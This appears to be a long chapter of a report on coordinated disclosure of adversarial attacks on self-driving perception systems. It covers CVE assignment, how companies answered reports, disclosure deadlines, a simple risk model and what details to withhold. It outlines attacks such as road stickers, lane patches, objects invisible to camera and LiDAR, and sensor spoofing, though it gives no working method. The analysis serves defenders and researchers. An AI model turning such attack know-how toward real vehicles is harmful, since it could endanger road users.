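The first message should say that the researchers have found a safety-related weakness and ask for a secure way to send the details. It needn't describe the attack. An automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the message, so the researchers should wait for a person to confirm that the report has reached the team responsible for perception, and should ask for a case number. It also helps to ask that person to summarise the problem, because a security team used to network intrusions may take "the camera misreads a sign" for an ordinary product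 fault. If the company says a supplier is responsible, the researchers should ask whether the company has forwarded the report or expects them to.

Personal contacts can help. The team that found an attack on combined cameras and LiDAR, described below, included a researcher from Baidu, whose Apollo software was the target, so somebody at Baidu knew about the work long before any formal report. However, a contact in a research laboratory may have no authority over the product, so researchers still have to write to the company's security team.

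### CVE identifiers and the question of who owns the flaw

Many organisations use CVE identifiers to organise their repairs. Spring and colleagues explain that American rules require federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and that people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry needs a CVE identifier. Commercial scanning tools also look up a product's version and report the matching identifiers. Organisations can easily miss a weakness that has no identifier.

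Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC's home institution, asked in 2020 what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. The effect would depend on whether the identifier is assigned to an algorithm, a trained model or a finished product.

The CERT/CC note on gradient descent, mentioned in the first section, describes a flaw in an algorithm. CERT/CC published it in March 2020 as VU#425163. One of its examples is a closed-course demonstration in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, and recommended training models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other defences. It notified no companies because the note was generic.

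The note has no CVE identifier. Under the 2020 CVE rules, a flaw in a shared specification received one identifier if nobody could use the specification securely. Otherwise, each faulty product received its own. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single identifier for the algorithm.

Several people at CERT/CC disagreed with this result. No one maintains gradient descent the way a standards body maintains a communication protocol, so no one would be responsible for publishing a fix. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier, which would be impossible here. And some models trained with gradient descent never receive input from an attacker. These analysts preferred to treat the problem as a general type of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of such types, already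 listed it as CWE-1039. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The standard method assumes a reasonable worst case, which for gradient descent could be a car crash, so the flaw scored 10. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault. An app that sorts holiday photographs would also score 10, so the scores would not help anyone decide what to repair first.

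A trained model is easier to identify because it has a version and may stay in use for years. Spring and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN. An identifier for those models could come with specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, for which such a pattern is harder to make.

People copy and adapt public models, and nobody tracks all the versions or the products that contain them. As far as the group knew, an attacker could defeat any trained model whose defences they understood, so every new release would have an unresolved vulnerability from its first day. Researchers might respond by sharing fewer models, which would make it harder for others to check their work.

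In 2019 a flaw in Apple's Face ID received the identifier CVE-2019-8760. Apple said it had fixed the flaw by improving its machine-learning models. Apple owned the product and the models and could update the phones, so no one disputed that it was responsible.

For vehicles, it is probably best to assign an identifier to a product, such as one carmaker's sign-recognition software in stated versions. Engineers could then test whether an update had removed the problem. The car that repeatedly failed to display altered stop signs in the commercial tests would be a good candidate. The same weakness in another brand would get a different number, but readers could still connect the entries if each referred to the same CWE type. If the weakness is in a sensor, the identifier should be assigned to the sensor, so that every carmaker that buys the sensor can find the entry.

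### What has changed since 2020

CERT/CC last updated VU#425163 in June 2020, but the rules and institutions around it have changed since then. The CVE programme replaced its assignment rules in 2024, although the organisations that issue identifiers still have considerable discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, can record whether exploiting a flaw might injure people. Earlier versions could not, which was a serious omission for anyone scoring a flaw in a car. CWE has added entries for generative AI. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, set up a response team for AI security in 2023, so researchers now have a coordinator with relevant expertise.

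These changes make it easier to describe a machine-learning flaw and find someone who will understand it. But no one owns gradient descent, so there is still no owner to notify about a flaw in it, and the changes don't help a researcher find out which cars contain a particular model.

### The habit of zero notification

Machine-learning researchers have traditionally published attacks without first warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. Spring and colleagues call this the "zero notification paradigm" and contrast it with coordinated disclosure. They predicted that the two practices would conflict when someone published an attack on an algorithm in a widely used product, but not which would prevail.

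The habit has reasonable explanations. Adversarial examples have been public knowledge for years, and a researcher who improves a general method may have no particular company to warn. Academics are also under pressure to publish quickly. One list that Spring and colleagues cite had more than 1,900 papers on attacking and defending machine learning since 2014. A carmaker that received a report about each paper would have had five or six a week, and its engineers would soon have stopped reading the reports.

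The case for notification is much stronger when an attack works in the physical world on software used in vehicles, or on software that closely resembles it. Identifiable companies could act on the warning, and people could get hurt if they did not. Researchers can usually publish an attack on an academic image classifier, tested only on digital pictures, without notifying anyone first.

### What the lane-centring researchers told companies, and when

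The researchers who studied lane centring began notifying 13 companies in early August 2020. *Dirty Road Can Attack*, their paper, reports that ten companies replied that they had started investigations and that some had already met the team. The researchers released a first version in September 2020 and presented the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021.

However, much of the idea had been public since March 2020. The poster paper *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) named OpenPilot as the target, described the disguised patch and explained how it was designed, including the main equation. In three early tests, two based on recorded driving and one on a simulator, the software left its lane within 1.3 seconds. The average driver takes 2.3 seconds to react, according to a study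 the poster cited. The poster also linked to a demonstration video made from altered recordings. It didn't mention notifying anyone.

A capable attacker could therefore have started work five months before the companies received their reports. The private reports still had value, because by August the researchers had much stronger evidence, and a direct message is more likely to reach the right engineer than a poster at an academic conference. But they gave the companies advance notice only of the finished study, after making the basic attack public. The project's website uses the term "responsible disclosure", which doesn't make clear that this process fell somewhere between coordinated disclosure and zero notification.

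The researchers may not have thought of their poster, which won an award, as publication in this sense. Academics use posters to get comments on unfinished work. It is safer to notify the maker of the tested system before the first public presentation, even if the results are preliminary, and to contact other companies when the evidence is stronger. The website doesn't name the 13 companies, so readers cannot tell whether OpenPilot's developer was among them.

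### How many companies were investigating?

In the second study, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked systems that combine cameras and LiDAR. They designed a 3D-printed object that both sensors' detection software missed. In a simulator, a car running Baidu Apollo hit the object in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary traffic cone. The researchers had no access to most companies' software and said it was unclear whether other systems were vulnerable. They reported the attack to 31 companies that were developing or testing automated vehicles.

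By 18 May 2021, 19 of the 31 companies had replied. The project's website says that most were investigating whether, and how badly, the attack might affect them. Six days later, UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reported that 19 companies "had indicated they are investigating the new threat", which wrongly counts every company that replied as investigating.

The total also fell, from 19 replies in May 2021 to 18 in a poster dated 14 January 2022 (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), again titled *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. That figure covers companies that had replied and started an investigation. The group had counted 17 on the same basis in late April 2021. One company may have replied without investigating, which would explain the drop, or the difference may be a mistake. It is safest to say that 19 companies had replied by May 2021 and that most of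 them, perhaps 18, said they were investigating.

Zimmer and colleagues named all five recipients of their report, which neither of the other groups did. But they gave no dates and did not mention any replies. Readers can tell that it went to suitable companies, but not whether it arrived before publication or whether anyone read it.

### What a reply shows

A reply shows that the message reached someone who could answer it. If the company says it is investigating, that is some evidence that it took the report seriously, but "investigating" could mean a month of tests or one engineer reading the abstract. A company whose cars were badly affected and one whose cars were safe could send the same polite email. None of the three records states how many companies reproduced the attack or found that their vehicles were vulnerable. (Whether anyone then repaired anything is a further question.)

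Silence is just as hard to interpret. Twelve of the 31 companies had not replied by May 2021, which does not show that they were either safe or negligent. Their security teams may never have received the message, their lawyers may have advised them not to answer, or some may have read the report and decided that it did not apply to them.

The response rates, 77% for lane centring and 61% for the combined sensors, are also less different than they look. With two fewer replies, the lane-centring rate would have been 62%.

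Researchers could make these records much more informative with little effort by publishing dated counts of how many companies acknowledged the report in person, how many repeated the attack on their own system, and how many found that system affected or unaffected. They could do this without naming anyone. Even "no company has told us the result of its investigation" would help readers, who might otherwise take a high response rate as evidence that the vulnerability, or its repair, is widespread.

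### Whether reporting policies cover attacks on perception

A company can have a reporting channel without accepting this kind of report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They distinguished vulnerability disclosure programmes, which explain how to report a flaw, from bug bounties, which also pay for reports. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

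Of the companies that addressed adversarial examples, 80% put them in scope. Even if all 48 companies had addressed them, 80% would be only about 38 companies, or 15% of the full sample. Most of the rest had no channel or did not mention AI, so a researcher would have to ask.

How a researcher describes the problem may also matter. Policies accepted flaws defined by the security goal they violate in 91% of cases, but accepted hallucinations, in which a model invents something without an attacker's help, in only 17%. A hurried employee could easily mistake a phantom obstacle for a hallucination, so the researcher should explain at the start of the report that an outsider can deliberately cause the false detection, and what the vehicle may do as a result.

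Piao and colleagues took their sample from lists of AI products such as foundation models and coding assistants, so their percentages don't describe carmakers or sensor makers. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for those industries. Many large carmakers have a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. General Motors, for example, opened a disclosure programme on HackerOne in 2016, and Tesla has long paid for reports of security flaws in its cars. But these programmes developed around computer intrusions, and their terms can be a poor fit for perception attacks.

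A company may accept a report without treating everything in it as a vulnerability worth paying for. The clearest example is Tesla's 2019 response to researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, who had used stickers on the road to mislead Autopilot. Tesla said this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override the system at any time, and that the findings did not qualify for a bounty. It also praised the group's skill and said it looked forward to future reports.

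Tesla's argument about the driver cannot apply to a robotaxi. NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance also advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, LiDAR spoofing and deliberately caused machine-learning errors. A company that follows this advice in its engineering has little reason to exclude the same attacks from its reporting policy.

Common bounty conditions cause further problems. Many programmes exclude attacks that need physical access to the device, and it is unclear whether a sticker on a sign a hundred metres away counts. Most want proof that the attack works on the company's product, which a researcher who has tested only an open model cannot provide. Some forbid publication without the company's consent. Researchers who intend to publish should read these terms before accepting payment, and may prefer to send the report to the company's security address without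 claiming a bounty.

Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by adding a few lines to their policies. They could say that they accept reports of attacks that change what their sensors or perception software detect, including attacks that only alter the surroundings, whether or not they pay for the reports. They could also accept evidence from a similar open model as a reason to test their own, and ask people not to try the attack in traffic.

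## Choosing when to publish

Once a company has the report, someone has to set a publication date. The standard notice periods in software security, which researchers could adopt, may be too short for perception vulnerabilities. The organisations that set them had mainly ordinary software in mind, which a company can often patch within weeks, whereas a weak sensor in a car can take far longer to deal with.

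### The standard periods

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that rule. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects indefinite secrecy, because people who find vulnerabilities and see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to force the company to act. It shortens the period if attackers are already using the vulnerability and extends it for "hard changes", such as changes to a technical standard.

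Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure period. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, gave a company 90 days to release a patch and its customers another 30 to install it before the team published the details. If the company had no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, unless the company promised one within another 14 days.

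Other organisations chose longer periods. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows 120 days, with no extensions. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) set no fixed period by default, partly because the company expected its AI systems to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix.

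A month later, Project Zero began naming the company, the product and the deadline within a week of each report. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomed the added pressure but noted that Google is not a neutral party. Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, wanted to shorten what he called the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier having a fix ready and the companies that use its software passing it on. Cars can have the same gap, because a perception supplier may finish a fix long before the carmaker has tested and distributed it.

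### The shorter deadlines of 2026

Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, and will shorten this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives three reasons for the deadline, all involving large language models. These models make an attacker more likely to find the same bug while it is still secret. They can also turn a patch into a working attack almost at once, so waiting for customers to install the patch protects them less than it used to. Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has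 no time to negotiate over each one.

Anthropic followed three days later. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure period for serious flaws found by its Claude models from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, and allows 45 days for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. This exception could matter for vehicles.

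Some evidence supports the claim about secrecy. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that eleven people reported within six weeks, and a planned five-day embargo that lasted only hours. It is less clear that companies can keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every patch. Still, setting a deadline doesn't add people to do the work, and the researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

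These reasons apply only partly to perception. An attacker can learn where a flaw was from a software patch, but it is harder to work out the old weakness from a retrained model. Rediscovery is a more serious concern because a language model can help someone write the software for an attack on an open detector, although that person still has to make the attack work on a road. The argument about volume would apply only if carmakers began to receive a comparable number of perception reports.

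### How long a car takes

A company that retrains a model has to produce examples of the attack, train on them, and check that the new model still detects everything the old one did. Hurrying the last step is risky, because an update that makes the model miss one pedestrian in ten thousand affects every car on every trip and could injure more people than the attack would. A carmaker with several cameras and model years may have to repeat the check for each combination. Replacing a sensor also requires a redesigned part, a supplier that can make enough of them, and a workshop appointment for every privately owned car.

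Known repair times for cars range from days to years, although the best-documented cases involve computer intrusions rather than attacks on perception. In 2016 Tesla said it had sent a fix to its cars within ten days of a report from Tencent's researchers. Greenberg wrote in Wired in 2015 that General Motors had taken nearly five years to fully protect its cars against an attack that researchers reported privately in 2010. Carmakers then had few ways to update cars remotely, so the delay doesn't show that GM ignored the report.

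Consumer electronics give a rough idea of how quickly a well-equipped company can fix a flaw. Google's Android team patched a serious flaw in the Pixel 10 phone in 71 days, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). For Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the design of computer processors, Google Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days. That allowed time only for software changes that reduced the danger, and nobody replaced the processors already in use. The Dutch government's 2013 guideline on responsible disclosure suggested 60 days for software and six months for hardware.

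Forty-five days may therefore be enough for a carmaker to reproduce an attack and choose a temporary precaution. Ninety days could be enough for a robotaxi operator to retrain and test one model on one type of vehicle, if the work goes well. Neither period is realistic for replacing sensors in cars that people already own. CERT/CC does make an exception for hard changes, and Project Zero may still give extra time for hardware.

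### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let r be the chance that someone misuses the weakness in a given month while it is secret, and suppose that publication multiplies this chance by k. The company needs a months to mitigate the weakness if it receives only a private report, and b months if the weakness is public. Adding up the monthly chances gives an exposure of r × a for silence and k × r × b for immediate publication. (The sum is close to the probability of at least one misuse as long as it is small.) Publishing at once is better only if

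k × b < a.

The figures that follow are invented. If k is 5 and b is 12 months, immediate publication gives an exposure of 5 × 12 × r = 60r. Silence gives 24r if the company finishes in 24 months, but 120r if it does nothing and the cars stay in service for another 120 months.

Now suppose the researchers allow six months and half of the companies finish in that time. Every company's cars face up to six months of the lower risk, and half then face a year of the higher one:

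6r + 0.5 × 60r = 36r.

| Choice | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Silence, and the company finishes in 24 months | 24r |
| Six months' notice, and half of the companies finish | 36r |
| Immediate publication | 60r |
| Silence, and the company does nothing | 120r |

Silence gives the lowest exposure if the company is sure to act, but researchers usually can't know that. If q is the chance that the company does nothing, the expected exposure under silence is 24r × (1 − q) + 120r × q. This exceeds 36r once q is above 12.5%, so on these figures researchers should set a deadline if they think the chance of inaction is higher than that.

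The result is very sensitive to k. If publication only doubles the risk, the six-month notice period gives 18r, which is better than every other choice in the table. If publication multiplies the risk by 20, the same notice period gives 126r, which is slightly worse than staying silent when the company never acts. Publishing less detail may lower k, so when to publish depends partly on what to publish.

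The monthly risk r multiplies every result, so it doesn't affect their order. In this model, therefore, AI helping attackers find bugs doesn't by itself justify a shorter notice period. The bugs also have to be ones that attackers would find without the publication, so that publishing adds less danger and k falls. Project Zero claims this about software. For an attack that needs special equipment and patience at the roadside, a published method might still make a large difference.

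Nobody can yet estimate these quantities reliably for vehicles. The lack of confirmed attacks on robotaxis, years after the first publications, suggests that k × r is small, but it doesn't show whether k, r or both are small. For a and b, the public records of the lane-centring and combined-sensor reports show how many companies replied, but not how many made repairs.

The model also leaves out severity. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets dates, reasoning that a worse bug is no easier to find. The model supports this in one respect, because doubling the harm from each misuse doubles every row of the table and leaves their order unchanged. But attackers may look harder for an attack that causes a crash than for one that hides a speed limit on the dashboard. Severity also affects how much risk a company should accept from a briefly tested update, which the model leaves out too.

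The model also leaves out the effect of warning people. After publication, a driver can stop using the affected function, and a robotaxi operator can keep its cars away from places where an attack would be dangerous. Either step reduces the harm before the company has repaired anything. But some drivers will overreact and turn off a feature that protects them.

### Do deadlines make companies faster?

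The model treats a and b as fixed, but a deadline is usually meant to change how fast a company works. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this effect mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a company chooses when to release a patch, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep the vulnerability secret. The company bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. The coordinator can push it to work faster by shortening the secret period. A longer period doesn't always improve patch quality in their model, although companies often argue that more time means better patches.

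Using data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the 137% figure means that the chance of finishing a patch in any given month is multiplied by 2.37, and that chance stays constant over time, the average repair time is divided by 2.37. Immediate publication would then be better only if it multiplied the monthly risk of misuse by less than 2.37.

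That threshold comes from ordinary software of the early 2000s, so it is at best a starting point for cars. Pressure can lead a company to assign more engineers, but it can't do much to shorten the time a supplier needs to redesign a sensor. Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had handled. Researchers may therefore get a faster response by involving a coordinator, without publishing earlier, though CERT/CC may have handled the cases that companies already took most seriously, which could also explain the difference.

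Project Zero's own records support this. Of 1,927 vulnerabilities reported under the policy with a 14-day grace period, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 in the next two weeks. So many fixes just after the deadline suggest that companies were working towards it, although Project Zero granted the extra time only to those that had promised a patch. The team has no comparison group, and it mostly reports to software makers that can update their products easily.

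A study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, seems to contradict this. The analysts report that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies. But they studied corporate networks, whose owners can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, whereas Arora and colleagues studied the companies that write the patches. The study also covered only vulnerabilities that attackers had used, 473 in all, so it can't show how often publication leads to no attack. Its findings are still a good reason not to treat publishing working attack code as an ordinary way to apply pressure.

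Publicity probably did a great deal to get an existing patch into cars after the 2015 Jeep hack. Miller and Valasek had shared their work with Chrysler for nearly nine months, and the company had released a patch that owners could install from a USB stick or have a dealer install. Wired published Greenberg's account on 21 July, and three days later the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The story drew attention partly because anyone could understand a journalist stuck on a highway. Researchers with a subtler attack may be tempted to exaggerate it to get the same attention.

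### Extensions

A company that needs more time will usually ask for it shortly before the deadline. With the invented figures above, one more month of secrecy adds r for each company still at work and saves 60r for each one that finishes. The extension is worthwhile if more than one in 60 of the unfinished companies would finish in that month. By that standard researchers should grant nearly every request, but the model ignores the fact that a company that expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

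Researchers can reasonably ask for evidence before agreeing to delay publication. The company could say whether it has reproduced the attack, which change it is testing, and when it expects to release that change. Anthropic offers maintainers 14 more days if they are making progress. That condition is sensible, although 14 days would rarely be enough to validate a change to a vehicle.

Researchers who have written to many companies shouldn't wait for all of them to finish before publishing. If each of 31 companies independently had a 90% chance of finishing within six months, the chance that all would finish by then would be 0.9³¹, or about 4%. If the researchers waited, the slowest company would set the publication date, and the customers of the other 30 would gain nothing from the delay.

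Project Zero abandoned its grace period partly because it kept arguing with companies about whether they had fixed a bug. These arguments would be more common with attacks on perception, since a retrained model may resist an attack in most conditions and fail in the rest. A fixed publication date avoids the dispute, provided it is late enough. For an attack that might affect cars on sale, six months is probably a better starting point than 90 days, with a progress check after about 45 days. A shorter period may suit a single robotaxi operator, which can restrict its own service while it works on a fix.

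### When someone is already using the attack

Most policies shorten the period sharply if attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic and VulnCheck switch to seven days, as Project Zero did under its 90+30 rule. Publication then reveals less to those attackers, so k is closer to 1, and it lets everyone else take precautions.

No carmaker is likely to retrain and validate a model in seven days. Early publication would instead let drivers stop relying on the affected function and let operators restrict or withdraw vehicles. The researchers should also tell the operator and the road-safety regulator on the day they learn of the misuse. They need some confirmation of the misuse first, which the operator's sensor recordings may provide.

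Even after one attacker has used the method, others may not know it. Someone who reads about a phantom obstacle in the news might try to copy it, so k may remain well above 1 after the first incident. This is a reason to publish the warning quickly but leave out the method.

### Preprints and conference dates

In academic research, the conference schedule often determines how much notice a company gets. A security conference may take six months or more from submission to presentation. If the researchers report the vulnerability when they submit the paper, the company has all of that time to respond. If they wait until the paper is accepted, the company may have only a few weeks, and the researchers usually cannot change the conference date.

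A preprint, a version posted online before or during peer review, can end the notice period much earlier. The lane-centring researchers released their first version about a month after they began notifying companies. Academics have good reason to post early, since a rival group may be working on the same idea and the first to publish gets most of the credit. But companies may plan around the conference date without knowing a preprint is coming. The private report should give the date of the first public version in any form, including a poster, a talk or a student's thesis.

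It is best to set the publication date before submission, when researchers can still choose a conference that leaves enough time or submit to a later one. They could also ask the organisers to hold back the paper until the event, which USENIX allows. The work becomes harder to keep secret during review because several reviewers read the paper, and a rival may publish first. If one does, waiting longer protects little, and the researchers should tell the companies that they will publish earlier than planned.

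### Weaknesses that will outlast the notice period

Some cars will have a vulnerable sensor until they are scrapped. If a company tells Project Zero that it won't fix a bug, the team publishes the details, partly to make companies assess reports carefully. This policy works well when the company considers the bug harmless. It is harder to justify when the company agrees the weakness is dangerous but has no practical way to remove it.

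In the model, b is then the remaining life of the car. With 120 months left and k at 5, each existing car's exposure is 600r with publication and 120r with silence, so publication can be worthwhile only if it helps in some other way.

Publication could lead the maker to choose a better sensor for its next cars. If each of those cars would otherwise have faced the secret risk, r per month, for 120 months, publication reduces the risk by 120r per car, so four new cars have to benefit for every old one. Waymo plans to expand its fleet at about this rate by the end of 2027, but a carmaker near the end of a model's production would fall far short. A private report may also be enough to change the next design, in which case the improvement doesn't count as a benefit of publication.

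For cars already in use, the company may be able to limit a function that depends on the weak sensor, for example by disabling that function at high speed. This can reduce b from ten years to a few months. Researchers can set the notice period to match the time this step takes and publish when the company tells owners about the change. If the company refuses to take even temporary precautions, owners have a stronger claim to know, because nobody else will protect them.

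A weakness is also hard to keep secret for ten years. Engineers change jobs, suppliers share documents, and other researchers study the same sensors. If the chance of a leak or an independent publication were only 2% a month (another invented figure), the weakness would stay secret for all 120 months about 9% of the time. Researchers who stay silent about a permanent weakness should therefore expect owners to learn of it eventually, possibly from someone who gave the company no warning.

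## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

When the notice period ends, the researchers still have to decide how much to publish. They could release anything from a one-sentence notice that the attack exists to working code and a pattern ready to print. Different readers need different parts of a finding, so they can decide on each part separately.

### The parts of a finding

| Part | What a defender gains | What a fellow researcher gains | What an attacker gains |
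|---|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | A reason to test products and warn users | A new problem to study | Knowledge that the effort may pay off |
| Class of system affected | Which products to check | Which other models to test | A rough list of targets |
| Physical principle | Where to add a filter or a check | An explanation to test | A starting point, with most of the work still to do |
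| Conditions for success | How urgent the repair is, and when to restrict a function | What to keep constant when repeating the test | Fewer failed attempts |
| Named products | Owners and operators learn that the problem concerns them | A way to check the claim on the same car | A specific target |
| Attack-generating code | A test that adapts to each new version of a model | A fair comparison with other attacks | The same adaptability, without writing the software |
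| Finished patterns | A quick test of the current model | A quick but limited comparison | Something that takes little skill to use |
| Equipment design | Little, once the maker knows what signal reached the sensor | A way to repeat the physical test | Often the hardest part to work out alone |
| The defence | A possible mitigation | Something to test and improve | Knowledge of what to get around |

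Finished camouflage patterns differ from the code that generates them because they can lose some of their power when detectors change, which limits their value to an attacker. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a car covering that makes camera-based detectors miss the car. They compared it with six earlier designs, using finished patterns released by other groups. Five of the six were made for detectors that use a single camera view, but the new tests used models that combine several views. The researchers give this difference as the reason four of those five worked less well than their own design.

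Lyu and colleagues did not adapt any of the older attack patterns to their tests, so their own design's advantage may come partly from having been developed for those test conditions. A fairer comparison would refit the older patterns, which requires the code used to make them. But an attacker could use the same code to refit a pattern after a carmaker's update.

The value of withholding the equipment design depends on the attack. If an attack uses printed patterns, withholding details of the printer achieves nothing, because anyone can find one. LiDAR spoofing needs unusual equipment, and leaving out its design may delay an attacker by months. The omission doesn't hinder defenders much, because a LiDAR maker can investigate the weakness if it knows what light reached the sensor.

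### What openness makes possible

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the commercial traffic-sign study, reports that nobody had released code for the three earlier attacks it tested. The researchers therefore rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from the original authors. Two came within three percentage points of their published success rates. The third succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper.

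The group acknowledged that it could not reproduce the original experiments exactly. When a rebuilt attack failed on a commercial car, the cause could therefore have been a flaw in the rebuilt version rather than the car's resistance to the attack. The success rates make this unlikely to be the main explanation, but having the original code would have removed most of the doubt.

Publishing an attack can also keep carmakers from overestimating their defenses. Wang and colleagues tried three standard ways of cleaning up camera images before the mapping model processes them. These restored 54% to 81% of the road boundaries hidden by a conventional attack, but only 19% to 36% of those hidden by the group's own attack. A carmaker that had only the conventional attack to test against could have concluded that its cars were fairly well protected.

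That carmaker needs the new attack, but it could use a private copy. Public code also reaches companies that the researchers don't know about, and it lets outsiders check a company's claim to have dealt with the problem. A company that received a private copy under a confidentiality agreement has no reason to arrange such a check itself.

### What conferences require

Security conferences call the code, data and other materials behind a paper its research artifacts, and they increasingly expect authors to release them. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* made sharing mandatory for the 2026 symposium. Authors who wanted an exception had to justify it at submission, and the reviewers decided whether the justification was good enough. Under the symposium's *Submission instructions*, a paper would lose its acceptance if the promised artifacts failed an availability check.

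An ethical concern could justify an exception to USENIX's sharing requirement. USENIX's example is zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Authors still have to share everything except the sensitive material. USENIX also asked for artifacts to be available during review, which can give reviewers attack code before a company's notice period ends. A group that needs to prevent this has to say so in the paper's open-science appendix.

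For 2027, USENIX requires an open-science appendix but only recommends an ethics appendix. Authors therefore have to explain in writing why they are withholding attack code, but they can release it without writing about the risk. Reviewers may still object to the release.

Other conferences are less strict. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Papers*, for a conference devoted to attack techniques, asks authors to plan to publish artifacts "wherever possible". For its 2027 security symposium, IEEE expects authors to make public any artifacts they submit for evaluation. In 2026, the NDSS Symposium let authors have their artifacts evaluated without releasing them. secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts* says evaluators may not publish the material or keep any of it afterwards, although the organisers strongly encourage authors to release it.

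All of these rules allow researchers to withhold material. But at USENIX Security, withholding code can get a paper rejected, while releasing it usually carries no risk for the researchers. This gives them a motive to conclude that their code is harmless, so that conclusion deserves as much scrutiny as any other claim in the paper.

### When details help attackers more than defenders

One possible harm of security research listed in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is that disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities may help malicious actors. How much it helps them depends on what they could already do.

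In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose factors to consider when deciding what to publish. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each group can understand and use it. For defenders, they also ask whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

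Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosing ordinary software flaws often favours defence, because a maker can usually write a patch and distribute it cheaply. They warned AI researchers against applying that conclusion to their own field, because some AI research exposes weaknesses in people or institutions, which nobody can patch.

Perception vulnerabilities fall between these cases. A robotaxi operator that can retrain its model and update every car is in roughly the same position as a software company, but a carmaker whose customers own thousands of cars with a weak sensor is not. Even when a weakness is hard to fix, the operator of a driverless service benefits from knowing that it exists, because it can restrict its service, but gains almost nothing from reading how to build the attacker's equipment. It can therefore be better to disclose the weakness and withhold the instructions for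 building the equipment.

The framework lists factors to consider but gives no numbers for them, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about publishing attack code if they disagree about who the likely attackers are. Skilled engineers gain little from code they could write themselves, while inexperienced teenagers might gain a great deal if they can manage the physical part of the attack.

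In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" to name the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a finished adversarial pattern. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that a LiDAR can register someone else's laser light as its own reflection. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public.

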